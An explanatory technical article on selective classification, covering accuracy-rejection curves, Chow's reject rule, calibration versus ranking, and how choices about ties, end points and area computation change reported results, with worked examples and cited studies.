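# Accuracy-rejection curves and relative accuracy improvement in selective classification

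## What a selective classifier does and what has to be measured

Selective classification, also known by the older name classification with a reject option, lets a classifier decline to answer. An ordinary classifier labels every input, even when the label is little better than a guess. A selective classifier also computes a confidence score for each prediction and withholds the prediction if the score falls below a threshold, leaving the case to a person or a slower procedure. Its accuracy depends on how much it leaves unanswered, so a single accuracy figure describes it poorly. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the answered inputs against the fraction left unanswered. Relative accuracy improvement is the gain in accuracy from rejection divided by the classifier's accuracy when it answers everything.

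*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center and colleagues ran a model on past breast screening exams from Utrecht. For each exam, the model produced a probability of malignancy and a separate estimate of how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the probability alone determined whether to recall the woman for further tests; otherwise, two radiologists read the exam as usual. The model decided 38% of the exams, and the recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those achieved when two radiologists read every exam.

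This system uses a threshold on the probability of malignancy to choose between recall and no recall, and a separate threshold on the uncertainty to decide whether to reject the exam instead of giving an answer. Verboom computed the uncertainty separately because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability of malignancy is not always a good guide to its own reliability. The separate estimate also failed in one exam, where the model missed a cancer that radiologists had found and its uncertainty was low. Catching that cancer would have required a stricter uncertainty threshold, which would have left radiologists more exams to read.

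### The quantities

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, define a selective classifier as a classifier h paired with a function g that gives each prediction a confidence score. For a threshold τ, the system outputs h(x) if the score on input x is at least τ, and otherwise outputs nothing. An uncertainty score, like the one in the mammography study, reverses the order, so a lower score means higher confidence.

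Raising τ increases the *rejection rate*, r, which is the fraction of inputs the classifier leaves unanswered, and lowers the *coverage*, 1 − r, which is the fraction it answers. *Base accuracy*, A(0), is the classifier's accuracy when it rejects nothing. *Retained accuracy*, A(r), is its accuracy on the inputs it still answers after rejecting a fraction r. *Selective risk* is the average loss on those inputs. If each error has a loss of 1 and each correct prediction a loss of 0, selective risk is the error rate, 1 − A(r).

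Jafaridarabjerdi and Lin (2026), in *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions*, trained a network to decide whether a skin lesion needs a biopsy and simulated referring the images it was least certain about to a dermatologist. The network's accuracy was 92.4% with no referrals. Its accuracy on the remaining images was 95.1% when 10% were referred and 98.2% when 20% were referred.

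The data set held 10,010 archived images, so these percentages can be converted to rough counts. The model starts with 761 errors. Referring the most uncertain tenth of the images catches about 320 errors and gives up about 680 correct answers, leaving about 441 errors among 9,009 answers. Referring the next tenth catches about 297 more. A dermatologist would have looked at roughly two correctly classified images for each error caught. Retained accuracy does not measure how well dermatologists would have done on the referred images.

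### Two sources of retained accuracy

Retained accuracy can be high because the classifier is seldom wrong, or because the confidence score is good at picking out the cases where it is wrong. A little algebra separates the two. Write B(r) for the accuracy the classifier would have had on the inputs it rejected. Base accuracy is the weighted average of the two groups:

A(0) = (1 − r) · A(r) + r · B(r)

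Rearranged, this gives

A(r) = A(0) + [r / (1 − r)] · [A(0) − B(r)]

The first term is the classifier's overall accuracy. The last bracket reflects the ranking by measuring how much less accurate the classifier is on the inputs the score selects for referral than on inputs in general. For the skin-lesion model at 10% referral, B is about 0.68, so the bracket is 0.244. Multiplying this by 0.1/0.9 gives a gain of 2.7 percentage points, which raises accuracy from 92.4% to 95.1%.

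If the score is uninformative, rejection is random, so B(r) equals A(0) on average and retained accuracy stays at its base value. If the score ranks every error below every correct prediction, B(r) is zero until all the errors have been rejected. Until then, retained accuracy rises as A(0)/(1 − r), reaching 100% at a rejection rate of 1 − A(0). With a perfect ranking, the skin-lesion model could have reached 100% accuracy on the images it kept by referring 7.6% of them all. Rabanser and Papernot call the distance between the perfect-ranking curve and the actual curve the selective-classification gap.

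A classifier with a base accuracy of 95.1% and a worthless confidence score would also have a retained accuracy of 95.1% at 10% rejection. It would look the same as the skin-lesion model on that figure, even though the skin-lesion model has a lower base accuracy and ranks its predictions much better. Normalised measures such as relative accuracy improvement try to take base accuracy out of the comparison. This is difficult because base accuracy and ranking quality are not independent in practice. Many systems use the probability of the top class as their confidence score, and Rabanser and Papernot point out that better estimates of the class probabilities then tend to improve both the labels and the ranking.

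### Chow's rule

Which inputs should a system reject? C. K. Chow of IBM gave the classical answer in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, a paper of 1970 that Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. Chow assumed that the system knows, for each input, the exact probability of every class. The optimal rule is then to choose the most probable class and to reject the input if that class's probability falls below a fixed threshold. No other rule has a lower rejection rate for the same error rate. (Chow credited the derivation to a paper of his own from 1957.)

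If the probabilities are exact, the probability of the top class is the chance that the system's answer is correct, so a single threshold on it minimizes the expected errors at a given rejection rate. Suppose a system accepts an input with a top probability of 0.7 and rejects an equally common one with 0.8. Swapping the two keeps the rejection rate the same and lowers the expected errors. Such swaps stop helping only when every accepted input has at least as high a top probability as every rejected one, which is how a single threshold divides them.

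Chow also derived the tradeoff between errors and rejections. If the threshold is 1 − t, an input right at the threshold has a probability t of being an error, so one further rejection removes t errors on average. At a threshold of 0.8, five more rejections remove one error and four correct answers. At 0.99, removing one error takes a hundred rejections. Each rejection therefore removes the most errors at the beginning and steadily fewer as the threshold rises. With two classes, the top probability is never below one half, so if the probabilities are exact, rejecting even the most doubtful inputs removes at most one error for every two rejections.

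Chow framed the problem as a trade-off between errors and rejections, but a user may have a penalty for each rejection, a maximum tolerable selective risk or a minimum coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the same form of strategy solves all three versions. It accepts inputs with expected loss below a threshold, rejects those above it and, where many inputs tie at the threshold, accepts some of them at random. The result also applies when the classifier is fixed and imperfect, in which case the choice of what to reject depends on the probability that this classifier is wrong on each input.

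### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's guarantee does not extend to the estimated probabilities that a trained classifier supplies. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows this in an example with two overlapping classes. In the region of overlap, the classifier overestimates the probability of the first class and underestimates that of the second. A single threshold for both classes then accepts some doubtful predictions of the first class and rejects some more reliable predictions of the second. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but worsens the second, and lowering it does the opposite. No single threshold gives the optimal division between accepted and rejected inputs, but using a higher threshold for the first class and a lower one for the second does.

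They then tried class-specific thresholds on satellite-style images of farmland, sorting pixels into five crop and soil types. The separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than Chow's rule at rejection rates up to 20%. This result somewhat overstates their advantage, because the researchers tuned the thresholds on the same test pixels used for evaluation, and five adjustable thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can. The argument from the example does not depend on that experiment. *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules* (2007) also reports experiments in which Chow's rule was inappropriate when the probability estimates were poor.

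Some systems do not rank by top-class probability. The skin-lesion network of Jafaridarabjerdi and Lin computes an amount of evidence for each of its two answers, and its uncertainty score depends only on the total. Ten units of evidence for a biopsy and none against give the same uncertainty as five units on each side, although the network's probability for its answer is 92% in the first case and 50% in the second. Chow's rule would reject the second image long before the first. A score based on total evidence may still be better for detecting poor or unfamiliar images.

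### Ranking and calibration

Rejection can still be optimal when the probability estimates are wrong, as long as they put the inputs in the right order. If every estimate were too high but the order were correct, some threshold would still produce the optimal division. In the two-class example, the estimates were wrong in different directions, which put inputs in the wrong order and made rejection worse.

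A confidence score can be calibrated without ranking predictions well, and vice versa. A score is *calibrated* if the stated confidence matches how often the predictions are right, so that 80% of predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Ranking quality is how well the score places correct predictions above wrong ones. The skin-lesion model is right on 92.4% of images, so if it gave every image a confidence of 0.924, the score would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which images to refer.

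Suppose an engineer squares every confidence score, so that 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. This changes calibration, perhaps a great deal, but it keeps the scores in the same order. The least confident tenth of the images is therefore the same as before, and the accuracy-rejection curve doesn't change. The same holds for any strictly increasing transformation. To keep rejecting the same images, however, the system has to transform its threshold too. If it keeps a threshold of 0.8 after the squaring, it will reject everything that used to score below about 0.894.

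The word "strictly" matters because histogram binning, a common calibration method, replaces all scores within an interval with one value. Rabanser and Papernot first list it among the methods that preserve the order, but later warn against using it for selective classification because the ties destroy the order within each interval and make rejection there random.

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw class scores by a constant T before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. This can change how inputs rank by top probability when there are three or more classes, though not when there are two. For example, suppose one input has raw scores 3, 2 and −10 and another has 3, 1 and 1. Their top probabilities are 0.73 and 0.79 at T = 1, but 0.55 and 0.45 at T = 4, so their ranking reverses. In practice, this reordering has only a small effect. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of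 images in a hundred categories, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling improved calibration but left the selective-classification gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks, which can reorder predictions substantially, reduced the gap most.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* that a score that ranks predictions well is often enough for a designer who only needs to choose which ones to reject. The score also needs to be calibrated when someone reads it as a probability, for instance to set a threshold from the loss assigned to an error.

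### One curve under several names

Researchers plot the same measurements in several ways. Fumera and colleagues trace the accuracy-rejection plane to a 1994 paper, and the name "accuracy-rejection curve" comes from a 2009 paper by Nadeem and colleagues. Other researchers put coverage on the horizontal axis, or risk on the vertical one. When all errors count equally, each version converts exactly into the others. For example, the skin-lesion model that refers 10% of its images has a coverage of 90%.

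| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Skin-lesion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-rejection | r | A(r) | 0.10, 0.951 |
| Accuracy-coverage | 1 − r | A(r) | 0.90, 0.951 |
| Risk-coverage | 1 − r | 1 − A(r) | 0.90, 0.049 |
| Chow's error-reject | r | (1 − r) · (1 − A(r)) | 0.10, 0.044 |

In Chow's version, the error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of inputs, including rejected ones. It can therefore fall merely because the system answers less, even if its remaining answers are no more accurate. The equivalence also fails when some errors are more serious than others. A(r) counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy equally, so rearranging the axes can't recover a selective risk that weights them differently.

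A hospital or document-processing firm can use accuracy-rejection curves to find how many cases its staff must handle to reach a required accuracy, or what accuracy it can expect with the staff it has. Developers use the curves to choose between models and confidence scores. Hendrickx and colleagues cite eighteen papers that use them for classification. Which part of the curve matters depends on the application. Fumera and colleagues plotted rejection rates only up to 20%, which they considered the most significant range for applications because handling many rejected inputs takes too much time. The mammography system described by RSNA, however, left 62% of exams to radiologists and still saved labour, because the alternative was two human readings of every exam.

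## Drawing an accuracy-rejection curve from test predictions

To draw an accuracy-rejection curve, an evaluator needs to know the confidence score of each test prediction and whether the prediction was correct.

1. Run the classifier on labelled inputs that played no part in building it, and record the score and correctness of every prediction.
2. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
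3. Compute the accuracy of the whole list, which is A(0).
4. Remove the least confident prediction, compute the accuracy of the rest, and repeat until one prediction is left.
5. Plot each accuracy against the fraction removed. The average of these accuracies is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, or AUARC.

In symbols, let cᵢ be 1 if the i-th most confident of n predictions is right and 0 if it is wrong. After m rejections, the retained accuracy is

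A(m/n) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ₋ₘ) / (n − m)

and the area is

AUARC = [A(0) + A(1/n) + … + A((n − 1)/n)] / n

A running total of correct predictions down the sorted list supplies every point.

The test inputs must not have been used to train the classifier or to fit the confidence score. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared five confidence scores for one image classifier. Two of the scores had to be fitted to examples of right and wrong predictions. Gogulapati divided the 50,000 training images into separate sets for training the network, choosing among its saved versions, fitting the scores and setting thresholds, and used the 10,000 test images only for the final evaluation.

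Researchers with little data often use cross-validation, which trains several versions of a model and tests each on a different part of the data. Drawing a curve for each version and averaging the curves is then safer than pooling all the predictions into one list. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) explains that each version has its own calibration, so a confidence of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another, but pooling sorts the predictions as if their confidences were comparable.

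### A curve worked by hand

Suppose a classifier called Model A makes ten test predictions. From most to least confident, they are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, right, wrong, right, wrong. The last column of the table gives the accuracy that a perfect ranking of the same ten predictions would achieve.

| Rejection rate | Prediction just removed | Right among those kept | A(r) | Perfect ranking |
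|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 7 of 10 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.1 | wrong | 7 of 9 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| 0.2 | right | 6 of 8 | 0.750 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 6 of 7 | 0.857 | 1 |
| 0.4 | right | 5 of 6 | 0.833 | 1 |
| 0.5 | right | 4 of 5 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 0.6 | right | 3 of 4 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 3 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | right | 2 of 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | right | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ten values of A(r) add up to 8.468, so the AUARC is 0.847. Rejecting three predictions raises accuracy from 70% to 85.7%. Rejecting three more lowers it to 75%, because all three were correct and the error ranked fourth remains. Rejecting that error as well raises accuracy to 100%.

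With so few predictions, rounding affects the measured accuracy. A rejection rate of 25% would keep 7.5 of the ten predictions. Gogulapati rounds this up to eight, which gives an accuracy of 0.750, while *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* (2025) rounds it down to seven, which gives 0.857.

### The oracle and random curves

Two reference curves help in judging the result. The *oracle curve* is the one a perfect ranking would produce. Until the errors run out, all n · A(0) correct predictions stay in while the number kept shrinks to n · (1 − r), so retained accuracy is A(0)/(1 − r). After that it is 1:

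oracle A(r) = min(1, A(0) / (1 − r))

For Model A, the oracle curve reaches 100% accuracy at a rejection rate of 30%, and the area under it is 0.935. No ranking of these ten predictions can do better. Model A's own curve meets the oracle curve at 10% rejection, because the model's least confident prediction was wrong, and then stays below it until 70%.

Rejecting predictions at random gives, on average, a flat line at A(0), called the *random curve*. For Model A, its height and area are both 0.70. The curve from a single random order will fluctuate around this line.

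A curve can fall below the random curve. If Model A's score had ranked its three errors above its seven correct predictions, its curve would have started at 0.70 and fallen to zero, with an area of 0.371.

### What a flat or falling stretch reveals

When k predictions remain and their accuracy is A, removing a wrong one raises accuracy by A/(k − 1), and removing a right one lowers it by (1 − A)/(k − 1). At 95% accuracy, removing one wrong prediction therefore exactly offsets removing nineteen right ones. The curve rises where the removed predictions are less accurate than those that stay, is flat where the two groups are equally accurate, and falls where the removed group is more accurate.

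Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) write in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* that with a good uncertainty score, accuracy should increase monotonically as more predictions are rejected. This holds for the overall trend but not for every step, because even the least confident predictions of a good classifier are often right, and rejecting a correct prediction lowers accuracy slightly. On a large test set these dips are too small to see, except at the far right of the curve, where few predictions remain and the curve is noisy. A fall that continues across hundreds of rejections is evidence that the score misranks some group of predictions.

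In *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs*, Damke and Hüllermeier (2024) used several uncertainty scores to rank the predictions of a model that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. On three of six data sets, accuracy fell at high rejection rates when they used mutual information, which is meant to measure how much of the model's uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. As a possible cause, they showed that this score can be lower when the model has no information about the class probabilities than when it is split between two definite predictions. Some of the cases it had the least information about may therefore have been ranked among the most confident predictions. Two other scores meant to measure the same lack of knowledge produced curves that kept rising.

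A curve that falls nearly all the way means something different from a flat one. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave twenty language models the same 524 questions and recorded whether each model chose to keep or withdraw its answer, and whether it chose to bet on it. These two choices give a confidence score with four levels. The results include all three shapes:

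- Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 92.7% accuracy on all questions to 98.7% on its most confident 30%.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had a nearly flat curve. It kept 96.6% of its answers, and these were right 94.3% of the time, against 94.4% for the few it withdrew.
- DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85.3% to 55.1% at 30% coverage and 11.3% at 10%. Only a quarter of the answers it kept were right, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew.

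Gemini's score contained almost no information about which answers were wrong. DeepSeek-R1's score ranked its answers backwards, so reversing the order would have separated right from wrong almost perfectly. A whole curve can also fall like this because someone sorted an uncertainty score as if it were a confidence score, so that is the first thing to check. Cacioli treats DeepSeek-R1's case as a real inversion in the model's choices.

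A flat stretch at 100% is harmless, since there are no errors left to remove.

### Rejecting by fraction instead of by confidence value

An *accuracy-confidence curve* instead puts the confidence threshold on the horizontal axis and plots the accuracy of all predictions above it. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, objected that this curve depends too heavily on calibration, because two models can rank their predictions equally well and still have different numbers of predictions with confidence above 0.9.

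Suppose Model A's ten confidence scores are 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.88, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60. At a threshold of 0.9, it keeps five predictions, four of them right, so the accuracy-confidence curve is at 0.80. Squaring the scores preserves their order but leaves only the top three above 0.9, all of them right, so the curve rises to 1. This looks like a gain of 20 percentage points, but the accuracy-rejection curve is unchanged because it depends only on the order of the scores.

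Ashukha and colleagues therefore recommended rejecting a set number of predictions, as Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar had done in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option* (2009). Temperature scaling affects the resulting curves less, but it can still change them by reordering some predictions.

One can also step through a list of thresholds and plot accuracy against the rejection rate each one produces. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a paper on checking scientific claims, does this with coverage on the horizontal axis. The points lie on the same curve, but they may be unevenly spaced. If a network gives 90% of its predictions a confidence above 0.99, thresholds spaced 0.01 apart leave most of the curve without any points.

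Finding the least confident tenth of predictions for an accuracy-rejection curve requires looking at the whole test set. A deployed system usually has to decide on each input as it arrives, so it needs a confidence threshold fixed in advance, and the fraction it rejects may then drift. *Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking* evaluates rejection by fraction and rejection by fixed threshold separately, and reports the answer rate that the fixed threshold achieved.

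### Matching the score to the loss

The vertical axis can show any loss instead of accuracy, and the best score to sort by depends on the loss. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, proved that the expected area under a loss-rejection curve is smallest when the predictions are sorted by expected loss. This is because each point on the curve is the average loss of the k predictions kept, which is lowest in expectation when they are the k with the smallest expected losses. Sorting by expected loss keeps those predictions for every k.

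Their earlier paper, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), gives the matching score for three common losses. In each case, the score is the expected loss under the model's class probabilities p.

| Loss plotted | What it charges | Matching uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 for a wrong label, 0 for a right one | 1 − the largest p |
| Log | minus the logarithm of the true class's p | Entropy, −Σ p log p |
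| Brier | squared differences between p and the outcome | 1 − Σ p² |

An accuracy-rejection curve plots one minus the zero-one loss, so predictions should be ranked by the probability of the top class, as in Chow's rule. Entropy is a popular alternative, but it can give a different order. Suppose one input has class probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and another has 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. If the probabilities are exact, the first prediction is right 50% of the time and the second 60%, so the first input should be rejected before the second. But the first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 0.95, so ranking by entropy rejects the second input before the first, which would be correct for a log-loss curve. With only two classes, both scores give the same order.

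Hofman and colleagues tested this on forest cover types, using a random forest, which is a classifier made of many decision trees. For each of the three losses, the matching score gave the best curve, and the advantage was largest for the zero-one loss. They caution that the proof assumes the model's expected losses are close to the true ones. The choice of score can make very little difference in practice. Gogulapati's ten-class image classifier was right on 92.9% of the test images. Its top-class probability ranked a random error as less certain than a random correct prediction 92.30% of the time, and entropy did so 92.33% of the time. With only a single training run, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

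The result is also relevant to the falling curves that Damke and Hüllermeier found. Researchers often split a model's uncertainty into a part due to noise in the data and a part due to the model's lack of knowledge, then draw a curve for each. Hofman and colleagues call this practice somewhat questionable. The chance of an error depends on both parts, so a score may measure one part accurately and still produce a poor accuracy-rejection curve.

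### Tied scores

The procedure assumes that the scores determine a unique order for the predictions. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) states this assumption when it defines the area. When several predictions have the same score, the curve depends on how the software orders them.

Suppose Model A's fourth to seventh predictions have the same score and one of them is wrong. The AUARC is 0.847 if the sort puts the error first among the four and 0.908 if it puts the error last. A program that breaks ties by putting correct predictions first, perhaps because the label is the next column in the file, would always get the higher value.

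*Role Support in Knowledge-Graph Error Ranking*, in which one score takes only three values, avoids this by averaging over all the possible orders. No simulation is necessary. Suppose that b predictions rank above the tied group and C of them are right, and that the group has m members, of which c are right. Keeping j members of the group gives an expected accuracy of

(C + j · c/m) / (b + j)

For Model A, b, C and c are all 3, and m is 4. The expected accuracy is 0.938 with four predictions kept, 0.900 with five and 0.875 with six, and the AUARC is 0.880. Gogulapati uses the same rule and adds that a real system can set the threshold at the tied score and accept some of the inputs with that score at random.

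Joining the two ends of the tied group with a straight line overstates the accuracy between them whenever the group is less accurate than the predictions above it, which is the usual case with a useful score. For Model A, the line would run from 1 with three predictions kept to 0.857 with seven, passing through 0.964, 0.929 and 0.893, which are all too high.

Ties can make the curve rise even when the score is uninformative. In Cacioli's study, the small language model Gemma 3 1B had an accuracy of 60.3% on all 524 questions, about 73% on the most confident half and 81.1% on the most confident tenth. Yet its score ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly less than half the time, with ties counting as half. The order of tied answers is a more likely explanation for the rise than the model's low base accuracy, which is Cacioli's explanation. An uninformative score should give a flat curve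 at any base accuracy, and the accuracy on a random half of the answers would seldom differ from the overall accuracy by more than about four percentage points. With only four possible scores, most answers must tie. A sort that leaves ties in their original order keeps whichever of the six groups of tasks comes first in the file, which would raise accuracy if those tasks were easier. Cacioli does not say how the analysis ordered ties.

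### The end point and the area

At a rejection rate of 100%, no predictions remain, so accuracy is zero divided by zero. Nadeem and colleagues ended every curve at an accuracy of 100%, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does the same. This makes the plot look tidy, but it gives every curve a final rise that the model's predictions don't support. DeepSeek-R1's curve would fall to about 10% and then jump to 100% at the edge of the plot. Gogulapati leaves the value undefined. The procedure above stops the curve at the last remaining prediction, which loses no information.

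The end point affects the area, and so does the way of adding up the points. The plain mean gives each point the same weight. The trapezoidal rule joins neighbouring points with straight lines and measures the area beneath them, so the two outermost points count half as much as the others. Published work includes at least four versions:

- *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026), a study of language models, takes the plain mean of the accuracies, and Gogulapati does the same with error rates.
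- Yu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *CUSP*, use the trapezoidal rule and stop at the last remaining prediction. The curve then spans slightly less than the full axis.
- The Pap smear study uses the trapezoidal rule too, but divides the result by the width it spans.
- A curve that ends at an accuracy of 1, like those of Nadeem and colleagues, spans the full axis and needs no division.

The next table applies each version to Model A and to a rival classifier. The rival's ten predictions, from most to least confident, are five right, then three wrong, then one right and one wrong. The last two columns show a flat curve at 0.70 and a classifier that makes no errors.

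| How the area is computed | Model A | Rival | Flat at 0.70 | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 0.847 | 0.844 | 0.700 | 1 |
| Trapezoidal, stopping at r = 0.9 | 0.762 | 0.764 | 0.630 | 0.900 |
| Trapezoidal, divided by 0.9 | 0.846 | 0.849 | 0.700 | 1 |
| Trapezoidal, ending at A(1) = 1 | 0.862 | 0.864 | 0.715 | 1 |

Model A's area ranges from 0.762 to 0.862, although its predictions never change. It ranks above its rival by the plain mean but below it by every version of the trapezoidal rule. The rival has a base accuracy of only 0.60, and the trapezoidal rule gives that point half the weight. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that, for a related area based on Chow's error rate, switching from the trapezoidal rule to a simple sum can also change which of two classifiers ranks higher.

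These discrepancies shrink as the test set grows. For n predictions, the plain mean and the trapezoidal area that stops at the last prediction differ by at most 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten predictions and 0.0001 for ten thousand. The test sets of Yu and colleagues had 400 and 200 questions, so the choice could shift an area by up to 0.005. This matters little within their study, which treats every method the same way, but it is enough to make comparisons with other studies' figures unreliable at three decimal places.

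The area under the curve also depends slightly on the number of predictions. With a base accuracy A(0) of 0.70, a perfect ranking has an area of 0.935 on ten predictions, and the area approaches A(0) · (1 − ln A(0)), or 0.950, as the test set grows. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) shows that estimates of the equivalent area for error rates are generally biased on finite samples.

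Leaving out part of the coverage axis distorts the area however many questions the test has. Cacioli computes the area only over coverages from 10% to 100%, which omits the most confident tenth of the answers. A model that never errs therefore scores 0.9 unless the result is divided by 0.9. Cacioli also uses the name risk-coverage for a curve that plots accuracy, where higher is better. Most researchers use it for a curve that plots the error rate, where lower is better. Before comparing areas from two papers, a reader therefore has to check what each one plots, the coverage range, the end point, the method of summing, and how it breaks ties. If the papers provide the individual scores and labels, recomputing both areas with the same code is easier.

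## Reading a curve at a rejection rate, at a target accuracy and by its area

How to read an accuracy-rejection curve depends on what the user knows in advance. A clinic whose doctors have time to review one case in five can look for the classifier with the highest accuracy at a rejection rate of 20%. A bank that needs 99% of its automatic decisions to be right, and is ready to hire staff for the rejected cases, can look for the classifier that reaches 99% accuracy with the fewest rejections. A researcher who publishes a confidence score for others to use knows neither the rejection rate nor the accuracy they will need, and usually reports the area under the curve.

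These readings can rank the same two classifiers differently. The table gives the curves for Model A and its rival, the two ten-prediction examples above.

| Rejection rate | Model A | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.600 |
| 0.1 | 0.778 | 0.667 |
| 0.2 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| 0.3 | 0.857 | 0.714 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 0.7 and above | 1 | 1 |

At 20% rejection, Model A is right on 75% of the cases it answers and the rival on 62.5%, so the clinic should choose Model A. If its doctors could review half the cases, it should choose the rival. To reach 85% accuracy, Model A has to reject 30% of cases and the rival 50%. To reach 90%, Model A has to reject 70%, while the rival still needs to reject only 50%. The areas, 0.847 and 0.844, are almost equal and don't reflect these differences.

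Franc and colleagues call the clinic's problem the *bounded-coverage model*, which minimises selective risk subject to a minimum coverage. They call the bank's problem the *bounded-improvement model*, which maximises coverage subject to a maximum selective risk. Current papers use both models. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports error rates at 80% and 90% coverage. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, reports the coverage achieved at a range of target error rates and checks that the error rate on held-out data stays within each target.

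### Pitfalls of reading across

A curve always gives one accuracy at a chosen rejection rate, but it may give several rejection rates for a target accuracy, because it can rise above the target and fall below it again. Model A meets a target of 77% at 10% rejection, misses it at 20%, meets it from 30% to 50% and misses it at 60%. Choosing the smallest rejection rate that reaches the target would rely on a single lucky point. Even on a large test set, it is worth checking that the curve stays above the target over a range of rejection rates.

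Where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the measured accuracy also causes a large error in the rejection rate. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), the best image classifier reached 95% accuracy at 80% coverage and 99% at 47%. Each extra percentage point of accuracy therefore lowered coverage by about eight points on average, and mismeasuring the accuracy by half a point would shift the rejection rate by about four. For 1,000 images, moving from the 95% target to the 99% target means rejecting 330 more, of which about 35 are misclassified and 295 are correctly classified.

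The oracle curve can rule out some targets before the classifier's actual curve is drawn. A classifier that must reach accuracy a can answer at most a fraction A(0)/a of its inputs. This follows from the oracle curve's formula, which *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) also derives. For example, a classifier with a base accuracy of 70% must reject at least 26% of its inputs to reach 95%, however good its confidence score is.

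Published results often give only a few points, and readers tend to join them with straight lines. As with tied scores, this overstates performance between the points, a mistake that Hanczar (2019), in *Performance visualization spaces for classification with rejection option*, identified in error-reject curves. Suppose Model A's developers had published only the accuracies at 30% and 70% rejection, 0.857 and 1. The line between them passes through 0.929 at 50%. A system that switched at random between those two settings would keep five predictions on average, 4.5 of them right, which is an accuracy of 0.900. The setting with fewer rejections supplies more of the answers, so it counts for more in the combined accuracy than the straight line allows. (Model A's true value at 50% is lower still, at 0.800.)

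### The experiments of Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar

Nadeem and colleagues asked whether the best classifier without rejection is also the best with it, as they thought researchers generally assumed. They worked with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample. Doctors use them to predict things like tumour type, usually from data on fewer than a hundred patients.

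They compared five classifiers. Two were linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, which fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class and draw a straight and a curved boundary, respectively, between the classes. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. One SVM was linear and the other was radial, which lets the boundary bend. The fifth classifier was a random forest.

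Most of the experiments used artificial data, because real microarray data sets are too small to measure accuracy precisely. Each artificial sample belonged to one of two equally common classes and had 400 features, of which 20 carried information and the rest were noise. The researchers used a statistical test to pick 20 promising features, trained the classifiers on 50, 100 or 200 samples, and tested them on 10,000. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the curves. They chose the properties of the data themselves in 72 experiments, and in another 18 estimated them from real measurements of colon cancer, lymphoid cancer and leukaemia.

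They sorted the resulting pairs of curves into three kinds. *Crossing* curves swap order at some rejection rate. *Diverging* curves start close together and separate as the rejection rate rises. *Evenly spaced* curves stay about the same distance apart.

| Relation | Purely artificial data (72) | Data modelled on patients (18) | Total (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 40 | 3 | 43 |
| Diverging | 59 | 5 | 64 |
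| Evenly spaced | 12 | 10 | 22 |

The totals add up to more than 90 because five classifiers form ten pairs, so one experiment can show several relations at once. Counting experiments rather than pairs may therefore make crossing look more common than it is. The 43 experiments with crossings could contain as few as 43 crossing pairs, out of nearly 900 pairs across all the experiments. Crossings were also much rarer in the data modelled on patients, where they appeared in three of the 16 experiments that produced results (two of the 18 produced none) and the curves were usually evenly spaced. The experiments show that rejection can change which classifier is best, but they don't reliably show how often this happens.

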